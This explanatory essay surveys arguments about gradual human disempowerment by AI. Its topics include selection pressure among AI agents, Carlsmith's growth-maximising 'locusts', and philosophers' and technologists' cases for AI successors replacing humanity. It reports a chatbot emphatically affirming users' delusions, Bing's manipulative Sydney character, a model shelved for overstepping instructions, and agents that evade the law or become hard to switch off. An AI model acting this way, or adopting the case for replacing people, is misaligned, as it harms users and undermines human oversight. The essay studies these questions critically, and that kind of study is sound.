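When a society's economy or government is failing, other parts of the society can sometimes correct it. Governments regulate markets, and journalists expose government misconduct. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that these parts of society can also harm one another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

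A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If wages disappear, the government can pay everyone an income, but people then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government polices manipulative AI content, it gains power over what voters hear. If voters get more direct control over the government, anyone who can manipulate voters also gains more control over it.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, which she calls accumulative risk. She contrasts it with a single abrupt catastrophe, as Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?* In her scenario, AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, pervasive surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms weaken society until another event brings it down.

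Her scenario ends in a breakdown, whereas a society that has gradually disempowered its people may run very smoothly. Backup power stations and better defences against cyberattack would make a collapse less likely, but they would not restore people's influence and could even make a government run by machines more secure.

### Whether people would fight back

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both underestimate resistance. He says their accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so people seem to watch their own decline without resisting. He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many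 people who now fear for their jobs are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

He also thinks disempowerment might spread unevenly around the world, because the European Union has strong protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. Within a country, people whose living depends on AI could form one political camp and people who had lost their work to it another. Conflict could begin before AGI exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval, caused by people's expectation of superhuman AI, that changes or stops the development of that AI.

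Kulveit and colleagues had partly answered this in 2025, arguing that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Economic growth could hide the loss, companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, and automated security forces could suppress unrest. Anyone who held back from using AI, including investors who could see that owners as a group were losing control, would lose out to those who didn't. However, they do not treat the outcome as inevitable, and say that people can still intervene.

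Jedlička admits that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment might continue for a long time before any revolt began. He shows that disempowerment would probably meet opposition, but does not say when the opposition would win.

An invented model can show why this matters. Let *D* be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Suppose existing losses cause further losses equal to 20 per cent of *D* each year. Resistance reverses up to 30 per cent of *D* each year, but weakens as people lose the means to resist. Then

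$$\text{yearly change in } D = 0.2D-0.3(1-D)D$$

When people have lost a fifth of their influence, resistance is the stronger force, and *D* shrinks by 4 per cent a year. When they have lost half, *D* grows by 5 per cent a year. The change from shrinking to growing happens at one third. So even if Jedlička is right that people will resist, they could still lose by starting too late. Nobody knows the real numbers, but there is some reason to expect a late start. In Korinek and Suh's model of automation, wages rise before they collapse, so most people would have little to protest about in the early years.

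### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

Solving the alignment problem might prevent all of this. A person with a faithful AI adviser could ask it whether a new law or habit threatened their influence, and what to do about it. On this view, people would lose power only if their AI failed them, so gradual disempowerment would be another effect of misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that every AI system could do what its user asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. For example, an honest adviser might tell each fisherman that the fleet is emptying the sea, but that he will go bankrupt if he alone stops fishing. All of them would understand the danger and keep fishing. Similarly, a company's aligned AI could lobby faithfully against a law that would protect the public.

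The fishermen lack an agreement, and good advisers might help them negotiate and enforce one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest tools for collective bargaining and AI delegates that represent people's interests. So alignment could help a great deal if most people had capable AI systems working for them, but much less if the best systems belonged to a few owners who preferred things as they were.

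Another complaint is that *Gradual disempowerment* has no concrete story. It describes pressures and possible end states, but says little about who would give up which decisions, in what order, and why nobody would take them back. Its defenders can answer that many sequences could lead to the same result, so no single one has to be likely. Still, at least one detailed sequence would let critics look for the step where people would probably object.

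*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that AI systems competing for attention push governments towards visible emergencies. Experts on slow, hidden dangers get moved to crisis work or leave, and officials hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. Eventually nobody has the skill to challenge the AI systems, which go on applying the values people gave them decades earlier.

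Each step is easy to recognise from ordinary government, but the timescales in Sahoo's simulation are much less informative, because they follow from equations he chose and he did not estimate them from the record of any real government. In the simulation, human institutions decline past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if governments adopt safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions.

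### What researchers have measured so far

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own lives, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that risked leading a user to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe".

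Severe cases were rare. The most common danger, a distorted view of reality, was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases. In a typical severe case, the user suspected a plot or claimed a divine mission, and Claude emphatically agreed. Moderate or severe danger of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

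These ratings measure the potential for harm, and the researchers found signs of actual harm much less often. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never tell the chatbot.

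The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95 per cent came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the claim that people will accept a loss of control because it feels helpful. But users who had clearly acted against their own values were much less satisfied.

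Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, whose product they were studying, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual disempowerment*. All four say they measured something narrower than that paper describes. By their definition, a prisoner can be empowered within the situation if he or she understands it correctly and acts on his or her own values, so a whole population without political power could get a perfect score. The researchers suggest one link between what they measured and gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, more and more of society's work will reflect values that nobody holds.

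Kulveit and colleagues' best example of cultural feedback is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes behaved as a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This one case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through human culture, but it is far from showing that such patterns are displacing human ones. AI companies also now usually adjust their models to keep Sydney from appearing, which is the kind of correction Jedlička thinks such accounts leave out.

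Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process by measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Neither of these baseline figures is a sign that the economy had stopped depending on people when the paper appeared in January 2025.

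A single Gradual Disempowerment Index could combine such measures, but its designers would have to decide how to weigh national income against cultural influence, and how to tell useful AI assistance apart from a loss of human control. For example, a law can be long because an AI wrote it or because the lawmakers closed many loopholes, and a novelist who uses AI may have more influence than before.

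Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If that rose to the share that oil states get from their resources, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway is one of those states, with 30 per cent of its revenue coming from oil, and its voters still choose its government. A government with a high figure could manage without much of its people's work, but it might still answer to them.

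## Whether human values survive competition

A government can keep answering to its voters only if it survives, and it may have to compete with governments that answer to no one. Companies face the same problem, and AI systems may too. If looking after people takes resources, those that don't do it can grow faster and may eventually run nearly everything, even if hardly anyone wanted that.

### The selection argument

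Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which people run as software and can copy and edit themselves. Some go on enjoying music, jokes and friendship. Others cut these out and work all the time, so they earn more and make more copies. Bostrom suggested that people may have evolved their taste for art and play partly because a good performance shows that the performer has a capable mind. If minds could prove their abilities more easily, for instance by letting an auditor inspect them, performing would waste time. Some minds might hand over so much of their thinking to specialised programs that nobody conscious remained.

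Evolution has already produced creatures who love music and one another. Bostrom thought this was weak evidence that such values will survive competition, because if evolution had gone badly enough, nobody would be there to comment on it.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied the argument to AI systems that companies build and sell. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents can easily meet these conditions, because companies will give them different goals and limits, developers base new models on old ones, and customers buy more of whatever works best.

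Some traits that help an agent spread are harmful. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so it will sometimes earn less. People will also be less willing to switch off an agent that their daily work depends on.

An equation by the geneticist George Price describes how fast a trait spreads or dies out:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

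Here *z* is the share of its effort that an agent devotes to protecting people, and *w* is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. A bar and 𝔼 both mean an average over all agents, and the Δ*z* on the right is the change in *z* from an agent to its copies. Cov, the covariance, is negative when agents that devote more of their effort to protecting people leave fewer copies.

Suppose half the agents spend 20 per cent of their effort on people and leave one copy each, while the other half spend nothing and leave 1.5 copies on average. The covariance term is −0.02, so the average effort falls from 10 per cent to 8 per cent in one generation. The other term measures how developers change the copies. If they made every copy spend 2 percentage points more on people than its original did, the average would stay at 10 per cent.

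The outcome therefore depends on whether developers correct their systems faster than competition spoils them. Hendrycks expects developers to fall behind, partly because AI could go through many generations in a human lifetime. He adds that developers have already given up safety for performance. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules people could inspect and explain. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves and perform better, though nobody fully understands them.

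So far, though, people have done the selecting. Breeders made dogs gentler than wolves by keeping the animals that got on with people. OpenAI did something similar when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its instructions. But people can select only for what they notice, so an agent that merely seems useful may spread as easily as one that is. People would also lose much of this influence if AI systems took over designing and choosing their successors.

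Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense. He often counts an AI that takes someone's job as selfish, whatever its intentions. A system can be selfish in this sense while doing exactly what its owner asked. His argument gives good reason to expect AI to displace people, but less reason to expect it to be hostile to them.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

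Evolution has also produced a good deal of kindness. Vampire bats, for example, feed members of their group who have found no blood that night. Beren Millidge, who doubted that owning capital would protect people, thinks competition can produce values we would recognise, because human evolution was competitive and produced much of what we call goodness. He thinks many forms of competition may lead to cooperation, though not necessarily cooperation that includes human beings or produces values we would consider good.

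One condition seems to be that the competitors have similar power. A commenter pointed out to Millidge that evolution made humans good to other humans of roughly equal strength, but that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging.

Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion by going through the ways cooperation evolves. Animals return favours, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from a favour. Animals help relatives who share their genes, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but a group of AIs might do better without human members, just as a jury of adults would not reach better verdicts by adding toddlers.

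These arguments describe what selection alone would produce. But people have come to care about others who can't repay them, including strangers and some animals, and AI might do the same. Hendrycks replies that an AI that discovered moral truths and acted on them would still protect people only if those truths were good for humans. Developers can also train AI to care about people rather than wait for it to discover that it should, but it is unclear whether that training would survive competition.

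AI systems might also treat one another fairly and form something like friendships while ignoring people. Some human values would then survive even if human beings did not.

### A game with two players

Even competitors who care about people can end up neglecting them. Suppose two states must each choose whether to protect people or to defect by putting everything into growth and weapons. The table gives one state's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

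| | Rival protects | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

If the rival protects people, a state gets 4 points by defecting and 3 by protecting. If the rival defects, the state gets 1 by defecting and 0 by protecting. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, so both states defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by protecting people.

Now suppose that a state that defects loses 2 points as a penalty. Defecting then scores 2 if the rival protects people and −1 if the rival defects, while protecting still scores 3 and 0. Protecting is better by one point in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough to deter defection if it were certain. But if inspectors catch only 40 per cent of defectors, a penalty of 2 lowers a defector's score by 0.8 on average, and both states will defect again.

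The states can also punish each other for defecting, without any outside authority, if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each protects people until the other defects, and then defects forever. A state that defects first gains one point now but loses two in every later round. Defecting isn't worth it if each round has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to another. A weapon that could destroy the rival would remove this protection, because there would be no later round in which the rival could punish the attacker.

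The payoffs apply only if both states prefer a world in which both protect people. A ruler who cared nothing for people might not share that preference, and would then have no reason to agree to a penalty for neglecting them.

### Whether rivalry hurts citizens

Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe argue that competition has sometimes pushed states to treat their own citizens badly. *Gradual disempowerment* quotes MacInnes and his co-authors as saying that, under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". According to Schaeffer's notes on MacInnes's talk, a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. A technology that looks harmless can therefore make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

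Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its premises are hard to deny, but they don't establish how often the most competitive institutions are bad for people. Early farming may be one case. Many early farmers' skeletons suggest they were shorter and less healthy than earlier foragers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and it spread. At other times, rivalry between states has helped ordinary people because states needed them as taxpayers and recruits. AI could end that need while states continue to compete.

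Liam Patell's talk argued that two competing states could preserve their citizens' welfare. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* calls this a direct rebuttal of MacInnes and Dafoe, but the two positions are compatible, since MacInnes and Dafoe claim only that rivalry sometimes hurts citizens. The Schwartz Reisman Institute also presents the two-state case as one example of conditions that can preserve welfare, so there may be others.

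In the repeated version of the game above, two states that both protect people can keep doing so, but states may not reach this equilibrium. If each expects the other to neglect people in every round, neither gains by being the only one to protect them, so permanent neglect is also an equilibrium.

Cooperation gets harder as the number of states grows. When there are only two, each has one rival to watch and knows who cheated. Ten states form 45 pairs, and while two states punish each other, a third can get ahead.

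### Copying the winners

Penalties and agreements work only on rivals who would rather avoid a contest. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith looked for a version of the problem that agreements cannot solve.

Carlsmith began by setting aside the worry about human workers. He is confident that machines will eventually outdo biological humans at almost every kind of work. But parents can hire a security guard to protect their children in line with the parents' values, instead of fighting off intruders themselves. Similarly, each person might have an AI that earns money and provides protection on that person's behalf. Human values could then compete through these AIs, even though human workers could not keep up. Carlsmith found this picture strange and questionable, but he wanted to know whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if it came true.

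Carlsmith also set aside the technical difficulty of alignment. It may be harder to make an AI pursue something good than something easy to measure, such as clicks. Even if both were equally easy, good values could themselves put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. An AI that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies well, even if both pursue the values their makers intended. He thinks this is the clearest explanation of why *Gradual disempowerment* is still worrying even if AI is aligned.

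Other contests, like the two-player game, leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Civilisations racing to settle the universe might burn up much of what they reach, although all would rather go slower. Carlsmith is optimistic about preventing many such contests, because everyone involved wants the waste to stop, and better technology may help them make promises others can trust.

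But good values might lose even without this kind of waste. The usual reassurance is the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term Carlsmith takes from an essay by Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. For example, a person who wants to fill the universe with happiness and a rival machine whose goal is to fill it with paper clips both need energy, factories and weapons. They can behave identically until the contest is over, and only then use what they've won for their different goals. If they started with equal resources, neither should have an advantage.

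Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he called a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning a whole galaxy would let it reach the next one 1 per cent faster, the locust would burn it. The paper-clip maker would not, because it wants the galaxy for paper clips. It would also willingly sign an agreement against burning galaxies, which the locust would refuse because it wants to burn them.

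Agents that come to value growth for its own sake may outgrow those that want it for some other purpose. Competition could therefore push all agents partly in that direction, even if nobody deliberately designs an agent to value growth this way.

Copying the winner can fail in other ways too. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The winning method may involve tyranny or great suffering, so copying it would defeat the purpose. Carlsmith doubts that the success of liberal countries over the past century proves that decent methods win, because people have tried only a few of the possible political systems. Good agents may also spend effort making sure their successors keep their values, while rivals who don't care about that save the effort. Some values may be more persuasive than others. An agent that never asks whether it is making a mistake can also move faster than one that does.

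The need to keep people alive is another weakness in the strategy-stealing argument. Under that strategy, good agents compete now and spend their gains later, but people need food, air and safety the whole time. If an AI put off caring for people until it had won, they might all die before then.

The size of this disadvantage depends on how much the care slows growth. Suppose an expanding civilisation left Earth its sunlight, and so gave up one two-billionth of its growth each time a ruthless rival doubled in size. The civilisation would fall to half the rival's size after about 1.4 billion doublings. But fewer than 300 doublings would turn one atom into as many as the observable universe contains, so growth would have to stop long before the difference mattered.

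The sacrifice is much larger at the beginning, when nearly all the resources within reach are on Earth and people are using them. Moral limits can also require an agent to give up far more than sunlight. It could lose everything by refusing to deceive an enemy at the decisive moment.

### Attack and defence in space

Locusts are less dangerous if they can't take what others already hold. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defenders have the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him.

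Their view has some support from physics. Defenders can use all the matter and energy of their own galaxy, but attackers from another galaxy must send their forces across an enormous distance. The speed of light also limits what locusts can gain by burning galaxies, because close to that limit even a huge amount of energy adds very little speed.

At speeds further below that of light, a small gain in speed can be decisive. Suppose that good settlers travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light and locusts travel 1 per cent faster. Even if the settlers leave a thousand years earlier, the locusts will be first to everything more than about 91,000 light years away, a distance less than the width of the Milky Way.

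Attackers also have the advantage of choosing where to strike, while defenders must guard everything they own. A one-kilogram object moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries more energy than 100 megatons of TNT. If launched from the nearest star, it would reach Earth only about two weeks after the light from the launch.

Suppose locusts have five times the resources of a good civilisation. If attackers need ten times the defenders' forces to win, the civilisation can protect itself with about half its resources and spend the rest on what it values. If attackers need only twice the forces, the civilisation will lose even if it spends everything on defence. Nobody has fought a war between stars, so we have no record to estimate the real ratio from. An advantage for defenders in deep space would also do little for people during the earlier period, when rival AI systems share one planet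 with them.

### Preventing the competition

Carlsmith tentatively concluded that the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least to keep out agents with locust-like values. Governments might forbid anyone to create such agents, or restrict military growth and the settlement of space.

Bostrom had proposed a more centralised solution in 2004. He argued that controlling evolution in the long run would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a single AI. A singleton could still allow some competition. It could tax those who cared only about growth and use the money to support those who lived in more valuable ways.

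A single power would have no foreign rival that could force it to neglect people. But its citizens could not escape to another country, and no competitor could profit from its mistakes. Even if it were kind, people might live like well-kept pets. Carlsmith compared this kind of control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also warned that people who ask for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may instead get one that is totalitarian, incompetent or stagnant.

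A singleton might not stop selection either. Ministries, officials and copies of AI systems could still compete for budgets and influence inside it, and those that pursued growth hardest would have an advantage. A civilisation that had restrained itself could also lose to aliens that hadn't, although Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens close enough to matter.

Several powers acting together could instead impose the kind of penalty that changed the two-player game. Hendrycks thinks one of the more promising remedies is for cooperators to form alliances against those who exploit them. He thinks every remedy has flaws, and recommends combining several whose flaws differ.

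How much control is worth risking depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might still contain some things of value. Locusts would probably have to build spaceships and keep getting cleverer, and perhaps any mind that can understand itself and its surroundings is conscious. They might also cooperate with one another, though he doubts they would be kind to the weak. Human beings would be among the weak, so even a world with these things of value would offer them little. Carlsmith thinks such a world could still be bad enough that people should not simply let competition run.

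A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every set of values except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem easier if locusts turned out to be the only serious exception to strategy stealing. Such a rule would interfere with far fewer people than a world government that restricted all competition. But enforcing the rule would require a reliable way to discover what an AI system values.

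## Whether AI successors could make human replacement acceptable

Carlsmith's locusts would be poor heirs to human civilisation, since they care about nothing except growth. But some people think that AI systems with better values would be good heirs, and that a future without human beings could be better than one with them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What makes a future good is how much happiness, love, discovery and so on it contains, whatever species has them.
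2. AI minds could have more of these things than human beings can.
3. A future without human beings could therefore be better than one with them.
4. People should therefore let AI replace them.

Even if AI successors would be better off than human beings, it doesn't follow that people should let themselves be replaced. Another family might be happier in your house than you are, but you aren't obliged to give it to them. Supporters of replacement also have to show that people owe the future this much, and that AI minds and human beings couldn't both flourish.

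### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller tried to fill both gaps with *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumed that people will be able to build artificial minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumed that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

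Shiller began with the common belief that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, even though the victims would not have been born under a different policy. He found no good reason to condemn harming future generations in this way while excusing a failure to help them. He concluded that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations, whoever they turn out to be, when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. Because human beings use land, energy and materials that could support artificial minds with far better lives, he argued, the "good and decent thing" would be to engineer our own extinction.

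He ruled out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He left open whether anyone has a duty to do this, and accepted that some readers would treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

One objection to replacing humans is that struggle and weakness give human life its depth. Shiller replied that designers could give artificial minds whatever weaknesses were good for them. He also considered curing human failings with medicine, but thought repairing our bodies would probably be harder than building better minds from scratch. Even perfected human beings would need a lot of food and space.

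Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, in 2025. His argument relies more on inevitability. He told Patel that no government or consensus decides how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He concludes that AI, or people augmented by it, will succeed us, and he urged people to be proud of this. In his view, plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI is designed and can design things itself. He ranks this change with the appearance of stars, planets and life.

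A change that important isn't necessarily good, and Sutton conceded to Patel that succession could turn out badly. He sounded more certain at the National University of Singapore, where, according to NUS News, he expected the outcome to be an "unalloyed good".

Daniel Faggella, who founded Emerj, would accept human replacement only by a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He wants people to build one, and considers permanent human rule a fantasy. He thinks human happiness and love are trivial compared with what other minds could achieve. He judges worth by "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers that let life persist and grow.

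Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Page calls digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and wants to let the best minds win. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* identifies the essay's author as David A. Price, who coined the nickname "Cheerful Apocalyptics" for people untroubled by AI pushing humanity aside. Page's reported remark leaves "best" undefined. Nothing guarantees that the morally best minds will win, and if "best" just means whichever minds win, it could describe minds with no moral merit.

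Page's view led to a quarrel with Elon Musk, who now runs an AI company. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 2015 birthday party for preferring humans to the digital life of the future, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told an Oakland court in April 2026 that OpenAI, which he had co-founded, existed because of that insult. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its original mission, so describing that mission as protecting humanity helped his case. Roytburg doesn't give Page's version.

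### Whether the total is what counts

The argument for replacement assumes that a future should be judged by how much good it contains. Anyone who accepts this may have to accept that human welfare isn't the highest moral priority even today. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) considers the view that a creature matters in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain. There are roughly 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human being's capacity, their combined capacity equals that of ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the world's population. Insect welfare might then be our highest moral priority.

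The two philosophers agree that some widely held principles lead to conclusions like this, but one is tempted to accept that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change the principles. Readers of Shiller have the same choice. He also applied his argument to animals, suggesting that people might replace all animal life on Earth with artificial minds that suffer less. Anyone who thinks a living forest has a value that happier machines couldn't make up for already believes that total wellbeing isn't all that matters.

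Even if only total value mattered, it would strongly favour replacement only when resources were scarce. They are scarce on Earth, but if AI settled other galaxies, human beings would need almost none of what was available. Suppose people use one unit of resources and get one unit of value from it, while AI minds have a billion units and get ten units of value from each. Giving the human share to AI would raise the total from 10,000,000,001 to 10,000,000,010, an improvement of less than one part in a billion. Shiller said that people could keep a token human population for the sake of diversity, and everybody now alive would count as one if AI settled billions of galaxies.

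### Whether anyone would be there

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a wealthy, highly advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to Disneyland with no children. Its machines might compose symphonies and explore the galaxy, but they would experience none of it. If AI successors were like this, their future would contain no happiness or love, however clever they were.

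Nobody can yet tell whether a machine is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that we don't know what consciousness is, what it does or how to test for it. In some theories, it depends on how a system shares or monitors information, which a computer might be able to do. In others, particular parts of the brain matter more. Alexander noted that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that today's AI has nothing like them. Consciousness might come with all advanced intelligence, or with only a few ways of processing information.

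Shiller replied that if artificial neurons did the work of natural ones, and the resulting creature behaved as we do, we would have reason to think it had experiences too. People reason in much the same way about animals. This reasoning is harder to apply to language models, because they have learned from billions of human descriptions of feelings. A dog's limping and whimpering are better evidence of pain than a chatbot's description of a headache, since the dog has never read about pain.

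Doubt about whether AI successors would be conscious counts heavily against replacing people with them, even for someone willing to gamble on a large enough total value. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious, and that a future of conscious successors would be worth a hundred times as much as a human one. Replacement would then be worth ten human futures on average, but would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving nobody to enjoy anything. If people built the successors and also stayed, they would avoid that risk and keep nearly all the possible benefit, as long as they didn't use up much of what the successors needed.

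People could also make the opposite mistake and treat conscious machines as equipment. In a talk at the University of Toronto, Sutton argued that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment*. He is right if the systems are conscious and have interests. That would be a reason to free them or not to build them, but not a reason to give them control of the world.

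### What the successors would care about

A conscious successor might still want nothing we would recognise as worthwhile. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future would be worth almost nothing unless it inherited human values in detail. He thought that even one missing value could ruin it. A mind that shared nearly all our values but didn't dislike boredom, for example, might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time.

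The argument is strongest for a single mind that pursues its goals with enormous power. Carlsmith summarises a simple version of it as the claims that intensely pursuing even slightly wrong values quickly destroys nearly everything of value, and that the future will consist of such pursuit. A society of many minds with moderate and varied goals might go much better. Human beings have never agreed about values, yet their societies have produced a good deal worth having. But competition may eliminate the moderate minds, and Yudkowsky's fear would then apply to those that remained.

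Alexander could imagine some AI successors he would accept and others he would not. In one story, robots with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, argue about politics and philosophy, make art we couldn't understand and remember us fondly. In another, an unconscious machine turns everything into paper clips. He thought the default was somewhere in between. Any capable machine would study physics because it is useful, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed. A million cooperating copies of an AI might also be more like a hive than a nation of separate individuals. He concluded that an AI he would be comfortable leaving the future to won't appear by default.

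Simple standards of worth won't identify such an AI either. By one common mathematical measure, the most complex string of letters is a random one, so anybody who valued only complexity would have to prefer random letters to a Shakespeare play. Nobody has defined Faggella's potentia precisely enough to test it the same way.

Supporters of replacement can answer that human values may be lost even if humans aren't replaced, because our descendants in ten thousand years may be as strange to us as any machine. Patel made a related point to Sutton, but drew a more cautious conclusion. He said that the Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Being human therefore doesn't guarantee good values, and neither does being more intelligent.

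Trying to guarantee good values raises another worry. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis feared that one generation would gain the power to decide what all later generations care about. He compared its leaders to poultry-keepers, who shape young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Carlsmith thinks Lewis was wrong about many things but finds it worryingly plausible that AI could give some people this power. Hanson, in Quillette, would leave such choices to our artificial descendants. Sutton considers it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants.

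But engineers can't avoid influencing what the minds they build care about. If they don't choose an AI's values carefully, training will still give it some, perhaps whichever values make the product sell best. Patel suggested treating AI more the way good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not planning its whole life. That would give later minds room to change, but it assumes that developers can reliably teach an AI such values.

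### Prejudice and attachment

The word Page used comes from arguments about animals. Peter Singer and other philosophers call it speciesism to give a creature's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species, and they compare this with racism. The charge would be fair against someone who thought a conscious machine's pain didn't matter because a machine was feeling it. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that an AI with no morally relevant difference from a human being would deserve similar consideration. It adds that we would probably owe such an AI more than we owe a human stranger, because we would be responsible for its existence.

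But equal consideration would not entitle an AI to take our place. A happy person has no right to an unhappy person's home or life. People may also favour those they are attached to without thinking that anybody else counts for less. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but that doesn't permit her to poison the stranger's child. Similarly, someone can want humanity to continue and still refuse to torture a conscious machine.

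The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in defending loyalty to humanity. He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought the only question left for a human might be which side to take. But people have used similar loyalty to a race or nation to excuse conquest and slavery. Loyalty to humanity seems more defensible as a reason to refuse to disappear than as a reason to dominate others.

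Sutton thinks it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as our offspring. If so, calling them offspring gives us no independent reason to hand them the future, because people could choose to call the paper-clip machine their offspring too. A person who has raised or worked beside a particular AI may come to love it, and that attachment could be as real as any other. But it wouldn't oblige people who don't share it to hand AI the future.

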